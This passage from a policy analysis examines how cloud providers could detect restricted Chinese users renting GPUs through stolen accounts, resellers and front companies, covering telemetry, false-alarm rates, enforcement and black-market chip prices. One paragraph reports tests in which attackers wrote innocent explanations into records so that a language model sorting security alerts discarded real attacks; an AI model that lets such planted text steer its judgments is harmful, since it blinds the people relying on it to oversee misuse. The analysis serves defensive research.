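Limits on GPU use give the provider another chance to notice misuse. Pranavahebbar says that on Microsoft's Azure the limit for some GPU machines starts at zero, so customers must request an increase before using any, and advises them to treat the limit like a credit limit and set alerts for large or sudden use. Even if an intruder imitates the real user's working hours, 64 GPUs running day and night will show up in the usage records. Such imitation was the hardest attack to detect in tests by Pandey and colleagues, at 83.9%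 against an average of 91.0%, though these tests again used artificial data.

If the account holder has sold its credentials, the same signals appear, but asking the holder about them is of little use because the holder will say that the new administrator and the logins from a new country are genuine.

### Resale shows unrelated users, if there are enough of them

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which has 1,000 GPUs and wants to sell time on 700, finds 20 buyers who take 35 each. The provider would see 20 new groups of users with different email domains, networks, start times and storage, and no group would work on another's machines. Engineers in the same company normally have at least some of these things in common.

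The method of Nandan and colleagues could be adapted to look for unrelated buyers sharing an account. It represents users and the resources they use as points in a network, and each use as a line between two points. Unrelated buyers would tend to form separate clusters with few lines between them. Nandan and colleagues were looking for security threats and did not test the method on resale. A university or consulting firm would also have separate clusters, so the provider would need to know what kind of customer it was reviewing.

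Many of an account's users may be customers of an app that runs on it, so the provider should count only the people who can start machines or run their own programs.

A single buyer is much harder to spot. If a Shenzhen company takes all 700 GPUs, the provider may see only one new team, and the bill doesn't change. But if the GPUs were idle before, power use rises by a few hundred kilowatts, because an H100 draws up to about 700 watts when busy and far less when idle. A new contract could also explain the rise, but the account holder should then be able to show evidence of the new business.

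When an authorized reseller gives each customer a separate account in the provider's system, the provider can apply the same checks to each account. When a neocloud runs its own login system, only the neocloud can apply those checks to its customers' accounts.

### Steady lending and front companies have no earlier pattern

Suppose 40 engineers in Shenzhen have used the front company's 512 GPUs through the same relay in Singapore since the account opened. After 999 recorded sessions through this relay, Drew and colleagues' formula would give the next session a score of almost 1. The system would have learned the restricted user's habits as normal, and it might raise an alarm if the front company's founder logged in.

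Nandan and colleagues' model made this kind of error. It missed a medium-risk event, a user deleting a storage area by hand, because that user had often worked with the storage before and the model treated the deletion as a repeat. Lending that began before the provider started monitoring would look just as familiar. If lending begins later, the provider can at least see a first login from the partner's network, but that login may look like any new colleague's.

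The provider can instead compare the account with those of similar customers. A company with nine employees and 40 users has more than four users per employee, which is unusual for a small drug discovery company unless it relies on contractors. CrowdStrike's system includes customers' employee counts, so this comparison is practical. But a GPU provider needs to know the employee count, and in the three-layer example only the reseller did. A good trigger may therefore depend on information from the signup check or the last scheduled review.

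Working hours wouldn't help a reviewer in this example, because Singapore, Malaysia and China all keep the same time, but holidays might. If hardly anyone logs in during the first week of October, when China has a long national holiday and Singapore doesn't, the reviewer has a reason to ask where the team is. This is weak evidence, since a Singapore company with Chinese staff or clients could also slow down that week.

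Links with other accounts may expose a front company later, for example if an engineer uses the same laptop for two supposedly unrelated customers. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a credit card fraud on a consumer platform in Southeast Asia in 2025. The platform's staff wrote special payment rules, but an existing signal for disguised devices, unrelated to payments, also tracked the attack closely. The fraud involved many fake accounts, as did the campaigns Anthropic uncovered, but a careful front company may have only one account.

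### Telling training from other work

The way a front company uses its chips might reveal it even if its logins don't. Heim and Egan listed some differences between training a model and running a finished one that a provider could observe from outside. Chips training a large model exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the outside world. Chips running a finished model for the public send a steady stream of replies to many internet addresses, and demand usually drops at night. Heim and Egan called this early research and did not test how reliable the differences were.

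Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested a related method in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded power draw, temperature, memory use and similar measurements once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Running a model takes one pass through it. Training adds a second pass in the opposite direction that needs about twice as much computation as the first, so it uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

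Rahman and Tajdari's detector distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labeled 3.06% of the other work as training. They had tried to disguise the training in 421 of the runs. The detector caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs. On single GPUs, it caught only 43% to 87% of the training when the disguises were unfamiliar and designed with inside knowledge of the detector.

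These results apply fairly well to cloud providers, because Rahman and Tajdari considered, among other cases, a customer who controls the programs but not the provider's underlying system. But a customer who rents whole servers with none of the provider's software on them may be able to falsify the readings. The tests also used at most eight GPUs at a time, while the front company's cluster has 64 eight-GPU servers.

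In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the risk of false readings by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished between training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be expensive for a customer who pays by the hour.

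Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, so their results may not hold for other chips. Fitting probes to thousands of GPUs would also be a lot of work for a provider that already controls its own machines. The probes are more useful to an outside inspector who doesn't trust the data center's readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) studies another way for such an inspector to infer how busy a GPU is, using delays in its calculations and memory.

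#### What the workload can't show

None of these methods can show who ordered the work. A model uses the same power whether it belongs to a company in Singapore or one in Shenzhen. The front company said it needed its GPUs for drug discovery, which can involve training AI models, so a detector that found training would seem to confirm that explanation.

Training does not by itself suggest a violation. Most customers who train models do so legally, and the November 2026 rule also covers restricted companies that only run finished models. A reviewer also can't learn from a detector whether the customer is training a chatbot or a video-ranking system, which the rule's exception for recommender systems may cover.

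The methods are most useful when their results contradict something the customer has said. Suppose 300 large customers have declared that they only run finished models. If the detector classified each customer once and had the false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would wrongly flag about nine of them for training. A provider can observe a customer for weeks instead of seconds, which should remove many chance errors, but not those that a particular program causes every time. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider can also make the detector stricter about what it classifies as training, but it would then miss more of it.

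### Amazon's keystroke case

Bloomberg (2025) reported in December that Amazon had discovered a North Korean working for it under a false identity, after noticing a slight delay in his typing. The case resembles lending, because Amazon had approved one person and someone else was doing the work.

According to heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, the worker was an administrator supplied by a staffing agency. He supposedly lived in Arizona, where Amazon had sent a laptop. His keystrokes should have reached Amazon's servers in a few dozen milliseconds, but they took 110, and security software on the laptop raised an alarm. Amazon watched him for a few days, obtained his job application and fired him. The laptop was in the home of a woman who had connected it for him and forwarded his pay. In July a US court had sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for helping to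 place North Korean workers at more than 300 US companies.

Amazon needed more than the keystroke delay to identify the worker. Underhill (2025), in *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*, reports that someone was controlling the laptop remotely and that Amazon traced the traffic to China. According to PC Gamer's *Keystroke lag alerts Amazon security staff*, his résumé settled who he was because it resembled those of other North Korean applicants. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said the company would not have found him if it had not been looking for North Korean workers.

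A cloud provider would find this hard to repeat. Amazon owned the laptop and could install monitoring software on it, but a provider's customers use their own computers. The provider can still measure how long a user's computer takes to respond, though the result is easy to misread. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A data center in southern Malaysia is about 2,600 kilometers from Shenzhen, so a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. A round trip to an innocent user in Manila takes about as long, and a slow connection in Singapore could cause the same delay.

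A short delay is more informative than a long one, because a computer that responds within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometers away. But if engineers in Shenzhen work through a computer in Singapore, the provider measures the distance to Singapore. The provider may also have little typing to measure, since a training run can continue for weeks after someone starts it.

Amazon also knew where its worker was supposed to be. A GPU customer may have staff in several countries, and the November 2026 rule doesn't depend on where they work. Proof that a user was in Shenzhen would justify asking who employed them, but it would not show that a restricted company was using the account.

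### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Nobody has published how many GPU accounts serve restricted users, so the following figures are assumptions. A provider has 100,000 GPU accounts, 50 of which are misused. Its triggers catch 80% of the misused accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the others.

The triggers flag 40 of the 50 misused accounts and about 1,000 (1%) of the other 99,950. Fewer than 4% of the roughly 1,040 flagged accounts are therefore misused.

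Suppose the provider checks only its 2,000 largest accounts, and 40 of the 50 misused accounts are among them. The triggers find 32 of those and wrongly flag about 20 of the 1,960 others. That leaves about 52 accounts to review, of which more than 60% are misused. At the 20 hours per review assumed earlier, this would take one person about half a working year, while reviewing all 1,040 would take about ten people a full year.

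The false-alarm rate has a large effect, as the next table shows. The highest rate in it, 12.9%, comes from *Towards Context-Aware Cloud Anomaly Detection* (2025). It was the best system's average in a test that included deliberately misleading examples of normal activity. The test covered cloud problems in general, so the rate for account misuse could be quite different.

| False-alarm rate | All 100,000 accounts: flagged | Of these, misused | Largest 2,000 accounts: flagged | Of these, misused |
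|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 140 | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| 1% | 1,040 | 40 | 52 | 32 |
| 12.9% | 12,900 | 40 | 285 | 32 |

Focusing on large accounts means finding 32 misused accounts instead of 40. That seems a worthwhile trade-off, particularly since much of the small-scale use would be below the November rule's threshold and might be legal. This approach works only if misuse is concentrated in large accounts.

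The assumed detection rate of 80% is probably too optimistic if most misused accounts belong to front companies. At 20%, the provider would find only 8 of the 40 misused accounts among its largest accounts and would still have about 20 false alarms to review.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, came to a similar conclusion about attacks on a simulated cloud company, where the limit was the number of alerts that staff could read. Simple rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With no more than 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. Better methods found far more within a limit of ten a day, but the share they found within that limit halved when the simulated company grew tenfold. Canale's methods also did worse on real login records, where they found the planted attackers within the limit only once.

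Using AI to sort the alerts helps, but it can discard important ones. In Canale's tests, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, along with 31% to 44% of the attacks. It discarded even more when the attackers had written innocent explanations into records the model read. Customers with GPU accounts could do the same, because they name their machines and projects and describe the purpose of their work. In a safer design, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to staff, and Google's Gemini 4 could close only some of the rest. The whole system caught 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day.

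### Which triggers deserve a human review?

A login from a new country is too common to justify 20 hours of a reviewer's time. Software can ask for a second proof of identity or send a message to the contact in the original signup file. Human reviewers should get the cases that are rare, involve a lot of computing power, or can't be settled by asking the account holder. On the evidence so far, these are the best candidates:

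- **The customer is about to exceed the legal threshold.** That means using 758 H100s or 334 B200s at once. Few customers do, and at this size a mistake about the end user could break the law.
- **A new user asks for many more GPUs.** In Microsoft's case, the newly added guest user made a similar request for ordinary processors. The provider can review a request for GPUs before it supplies them.
- **The payer, the contact details and the administrators all change within a few weeks.** The company may have a new owner, or it may have sold the account.
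- **Far more people can start machines than the company employs.** This is one of the few signals that a front company might produce from the start.
- **The account shares a device or payment method with one that the provider has closed for misuse.** A shared office network would be much weaker evidence.
- **The work contradicts what the customer declared.** An example is a customer that said it would only run finished models but has been training one for weeks.

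Requiring two signals sharply reduces false alarms if the signals are independent. If each catches 80% of misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, requiring both would catch 64% of misused accounts, or about 26 of the 40 large ones. The chance of even one false alarm among the other 1,960 large accounts would be about 18%.

However, signals often have a common cause. A company that opens an office in Tokyo will have logins from a new country, new administrators and probably more GPU use, all in the same month. If half of the innocent accounts with one signal also had the other, the provider would be back to about ten false alarms. Most of these should be quick to resolve, because such a company can show a lease and a list of staff. A front company can escape review by producing neither signal.

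A provider that reviews only flagged accounts will never learn how many misused accounts it misses. Nandan and colleagues recommend regularly checking a random sample of what the system did not flag. In the example with 2,000 large accounts, 1,948 are not flagged, and 8 of those are misused. If the provider picked 100 of the unflagged accounts at random, it would have about a 34% chance of including at least one of the 8, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the misuse.

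## What happens after an account is flagged or a route is closed?

In the earlier example, a provider flagged 52 large accounts, about 20 of them innocent, and it doesn't know which ones. It can question the customers, cap their use, suspend their accounts, end their contracts or report them to BIS. The more a response would hurt an innocent customer, the more evidence the provider should have first.

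| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the customer is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One unexplained signal | A few hours of paperwork |
| Cap on use | Poor answers from a customer near the legal threshold | Slower growth, or some lost capacity |
| Suspension | Signs of theft, or strong evidence of a restricted user above the threshold | An outage and lost business |
| Termination | Proof of a breach of contract | A forced move, perhaps with no chips available elsewhere |
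| Disclosure to BIS | Facts that point to a breach of export law | An investigation, or a place on the Entity List |

The provider could ask the nine-person drug discovery company who its other 31 users are. A real biotech firm that relies on contractors can send their contracts and invoices the same day. But asking warns a guilty customer, which can then copy its work elsewhere and leave. The question also creates a record, so if the answer is poor and the provider keeps serving the customer, BIS may later argue that the provider had the "knowledge" that makes a license necessary.

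A cap helps when the provider can't settle the matter quickly. If the company has 512 B200s, cutting it to 333 would bring it within the legal threshold even if the real user is in Shenzhen, unless BIS also counts linked sites or other restricted customers. At $2.20 per chip-hour, the provider would lose about $284,000 a month in revenue. A cap that only blocks further growth would hurt both sides less.

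How quickly a provider needs to suspend an account depends on the route. A thief may be finished within a day, so the provider should cut off the suspicious logins immediately, and can often leave the account holder's own machines running. A front company that has operated for six months gains only about 4% more computing time if the provider spends another week checking. A wrongly suspended customer can lose far more than its rent, which is about $27,000 a day for 512 GPUs. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, but an app that depends on the GPUs stops working for all its users.

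To terminate an account, the provider needs evidence that would hold up in a dispute, such as an invoice for GPU time the customer sold without the provider's consent. The provider also has to decide whether to give the customer time to copy its stored files. An innocent customer needs that time, but a restricted user would use it to take away the model it has trained.

BIS generally reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily report their own violations, so a provider has a reason to come forward if it discovers that it has supplied users in Shenzhen for six months. Below the threshold, the provider usually has no violation to report. A foreign customer has the most to lose from a mistaken report, because BIS can list the customer over a risk of diversion alone.

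### Why the user may simply come back

When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool of accounts. A GPU user takes longer to move because it needs many linked chips, but it can resume training from a saved copy at another provider. The damage to the user depends on how long each account lasts and how long it takes to arrange the next one.

| Time until a provider closes the account | Share of time without chips if a replacement takes 2 weeks | If a replacement takes 6 weeks |
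|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 7% | 19% |
| 4 weeks | 33% | 60% |

These intervals are invented, but they illustrate how one provider can review accounts well and still achieve little. Better reviews let it close an account sooner, but the user can find a replacement just as easily unless other providers recognize them too.

### Sharing information between providers

The simplest information providers can share is a list of customers to refuse. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed. Such a list works against a company that keeps its name, but a restricted user that has lost one front company will probably return using another. Providers would therefore need to share details that are harder to replace, such as directors, payment sources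 and devices.

US competition law is an obstacle to cloud providers sharing information about closed accounts. Courts are suspicious of competitors that agree to refuse a customer, and sharing prices or volumes could help providers coordinate what they charge. It would be safer for providers to share only the facts about a closed account and each make their own decision. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested, would also limit what the companies learn about each other's customers. A 2001 US law lets banks share suspicions of money laundering with each other and protects them from liability, but cloud providers have no equivalent for suspicions about who is using their chips.

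Sharing also spreads mistakes. If ten providers each refused anyone that another had flagged, the 20 innocent customers in the example might be refused by all ten. Providers could limit the damage by sharing only cases that a reviewer has confirmed, deleting them after a fixed period and letting customers contest them. They would lose some useful early warnings, but that seems acceptable while most alarms are false.

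### Reporting to the government

The article in Issues argues that providers should report verified customer information to federal authorities. It responds to the objection that this is surveillance by noting that the government would not see what customers store or run, and that banks already report suspicious activity. That response is good for company names and owners but weaker for login times and internet addresses, which reveal the habits of individual engineers. Foreign customers may also object to the US government keeping any file on them, however little it contains.

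More reports would not necessarily lead to more enforcement. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already overstretched by hardware controls. If the provider in the earlier example had reported every flagged account, large or small, BIS would have received reports on about 1,040 accounts, of which 40 were misused. Reporting after a human review would give BIS a far shorter list.

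Part of a reporting channel already exists. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, US-headquartered companies must file monthly reports to keep their exemption from the new license requirement for five countries. BIS could add large foreign customers to those reports fairly easily. The reports would still not cover a Malaysian neocloud, whose customers are harder for the US government to see.

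Tan also expects providers to bear most of the cost of vetting, and warns that vetting may push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. Losing large customers probably matters more to a neocloud than the cost of reviewing them.

### Where restricted users may go next

A Chinese company that loses a large rental can apply for a license. If it doesn't get one, its next choice will depend on price, delay and the risk of losing the chips mid-project.

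Renting chips at several unlinked sites, with each rental below the threshold, is attractive because it may be legal. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips would need seven sites if each chip counts like a B200, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips would need 109. Running a finished model is easy to split among sites because each user's request is separate. Training one large model is hard to split, and sites that cooperate closely enough to do it well may count as linked. The threshold therefore hinders large training runs much more than chatbots.

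Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. That is true of the data centers' total capacity, but even a huge one can still rent a few hundred chips to restricted companies.

**Data centers in the United States** are probably outside the rule, and Tan predicted that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese firms to consider using them. He thinks these firms have preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. That may matter less to a company whose work isn't sensitive, such as one training a shopping assistant.

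**Providers outside US reach.** The rule applies to US-controlled chips in every country, so enforcing it depends on whether the US can punish the provider. The threat of losing future shipments does little to deter a company that already has its chips and isn't planning to buy more. BIS therefore also threatens governments. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system.

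A company that has smuggled chips into China doesn't have to worry about a foreign provider switching them off. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) cites a December 2025 report by The Information that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips smuggled into China from data centers abroad. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

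**Chinese or older chips.** In the same article, the analyst Poe Zhao says that Nvidia's chips still make top-level AI work faster and easier but "are no longer the only path". Beijing has pressed companies to use domestic chips and is reportedly hesitant about the H200s that Washington now allows. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, reports that by September Nvidia had sent some chips to China under tight controls. Buyers are also turning to older chips. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, found in June that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

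### What the black-market prices show

*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives the most widely reported price, $2.8 million for a B300 "rack". A rack can hold dozens of GPUs, but other reports give similar prices for a single server. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the B300 server as having eight GPUs. The $2.8 million is therefore probably the price of eight GPUs, or about $350,000 each.

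*倒卖B300*, by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), followed the B300 trade from April to October. In November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times US prices. The table converts Caijing's figures at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Date in 2026 | Reported price of a B300 server in China | Source |
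|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8 million to $1.0 million | 财经杂志 |
| June | About $1.1 million | 快科技 |
| September | Over $2.2 million | 财经杂志 |
| October 10 | Over $2.5 million | 财经杂志 |
| November 9 | $2.8 million | Downing |
| November 26 | Up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |

Most of the rise came before BIS announced its rule in mid-November, so the rule can't have caused the $2.8 million price. 快科技 attributes the earlier increases to the US crackdown on indirect imports. Growing demand for AI probably contributed too.

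These are also asking prices, and Caijing gives good reasons to distrust them. One trader spent two months looking for a server to resell and completed no deals. He went to a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 other middlemen, but not the owner. The one time he came close to buying a server, the seller would sell it only if he also committed to eight more for later delivery. A would-be buyer sent him faked bank records. Several people may have been advertising the same server, or one that didn't exist.

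Even so, prices near this level would strengthen the incentive for hidden rentals. If a buyer ran a $2.8 million server nonstop for three years, the hardware alone would cost about $13 per chip-hour, compared with $2.60 at Caijing's factory price of about $550,000. A developer facing the higher figure might pay a front company $8 per chip-hour for B300s abroad. The front company in the earlier example would then keep about $2 million a month instead of $147,000. Stricter border controls can therefore make it more profitable to lend a name to a cloud account.

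### The first two weeks under the rule

Suppliers reacted quickly. Besides the drop in rental prices and the B300s that came up for sale, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) says that Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), an industry executive says Asian data centers are trying to "broker" their capacity into the United States.

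These are signs that open rentals to Chinese companies became harder to arrange, but they are weak evidence about hidden rentals. Existing suppliers have until February 17 to get a license, so most large customers have had no need to move yet.

The chips now for sale could also be smuggled. At Ferreira's price, a server moved from Malaysia into China could be worth nearly $3 million more than its factory price. In *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*, Amir (2026) reports that one seller was offering such servers to buyers in Russia. This offer doesn't prove that any were sold, but it suggests that a rule against renting to China could leave spare hardware for smugglers, at least until the data centers find other customers.

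### Should the US have left cloud access open?

Before the rule, Tan set out the arguments for and against open access. The argument for it is that it could give Washington visibility, revenue and leverage.

US intelligence agencies can obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so a Chinese developer that rents from an American provider may reveal what it is building. This is a reasonable argument for leaving data centers in the United States open to Chinese developers. It is much weaker for Datasection in Japan or Indosat in Indonesia, which are not American providers. In August, BIS was still listing the countries involved, so the US was apparently getting little information through the route it has since restricted.

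Rentals also earned money for cloud providers and, indirectly, for Nvidia. Nvidia argues that foreign developers who use American chips stay with American technology. Its immediate loss may be small. Stan reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected strong results despite the rule because demand far exceeds supply. Malaysia is more exposed. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks. Many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan, and someone else must now pay for that capacity.

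The leverage argument against cutting off cloud access early is that the US could threaten to do so in a crisis, but only once. Acting early would use up the threat and encourage China to make its own chips. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after the US extended its controls to subsidiaries. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. However, BIS has kept some leverage by reviewing licenses case by case, since it can still offer permission in exchange for something else.

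Supporters of controls reply that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip but allow its use over the internet. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Supporters also say that allowing rentals makes it harder to bargain over H200 licenses, because a company that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has less reason to want H200s.

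Tan doubts that individual rentals were large enough to matter much, and says INF Tech's 2,300 chips were far too few to train a new frontier model. But at the speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 in about 22 days. A run that size wouldn't match the largest American models, but it is still a lot of computing power, and other Chinese companies rented several times more.

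Restricting the largest rentals in third countries looks better on balance than leaving them open, because the US learned so little from them. This depends on how easily the customers can replace the chips. If they can get similar capacity within months, by smuggling or through front companies, the US will have given up revenue and some visibility for a short delay.

### What would count as success?

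It is more useful to measure how much advanced computing power restricted companies can still get, and at what cost, than to ask whether they can get any. If the goal is that remote computing "cannot" be used to get around the chip restrictions, as BIS put it in its press release, then even one hidden rental would be a failure.

A developer with $100 million a year to spend would get about 33 million chip-hours at $3 each, but fewer than 8 million at $13. Evasion would continue, but with 77% less computing power. Buying the original number of chip-hours at the higher price would take $433 million a year, which a startup may not have but a large company or a government might.

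Prices alone can't show whether this is happening, because they rise both when smuggling gets harder and when more people want AI chips. Dollar totals can hide a fall in the number of servers sold. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, reported on the size of the trade in September, but $1 billion buys about 1,000 servers at $1 million each and only 357 at $2.8 million. The most informative price measure would be the difference between prices in completed sales in China and in ordinary sales elsewhere, alongside a count of the chips.

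Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces could show whether new models still depend on restricted hardware, but not whether the chips were in Malaysia or China. Models released in early 2027 may have finished training before the rule.

The best measurement would track the capacity that Chinese companies used openly before November. If that were, hypothetically, 100,000 GPUs, BIS might find after the February deadline that licenses cover 30,000 and verified new customers are using another 50,000, leaving 20,000 unaccounted for. Some of those might be idle or in small legal rentals, but investigators would have a list of data centers to visit. Providers could also measure the share of closed accounts whose users reappeared elsewhere within six months, but only if they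 had a lawful way to compare their records.
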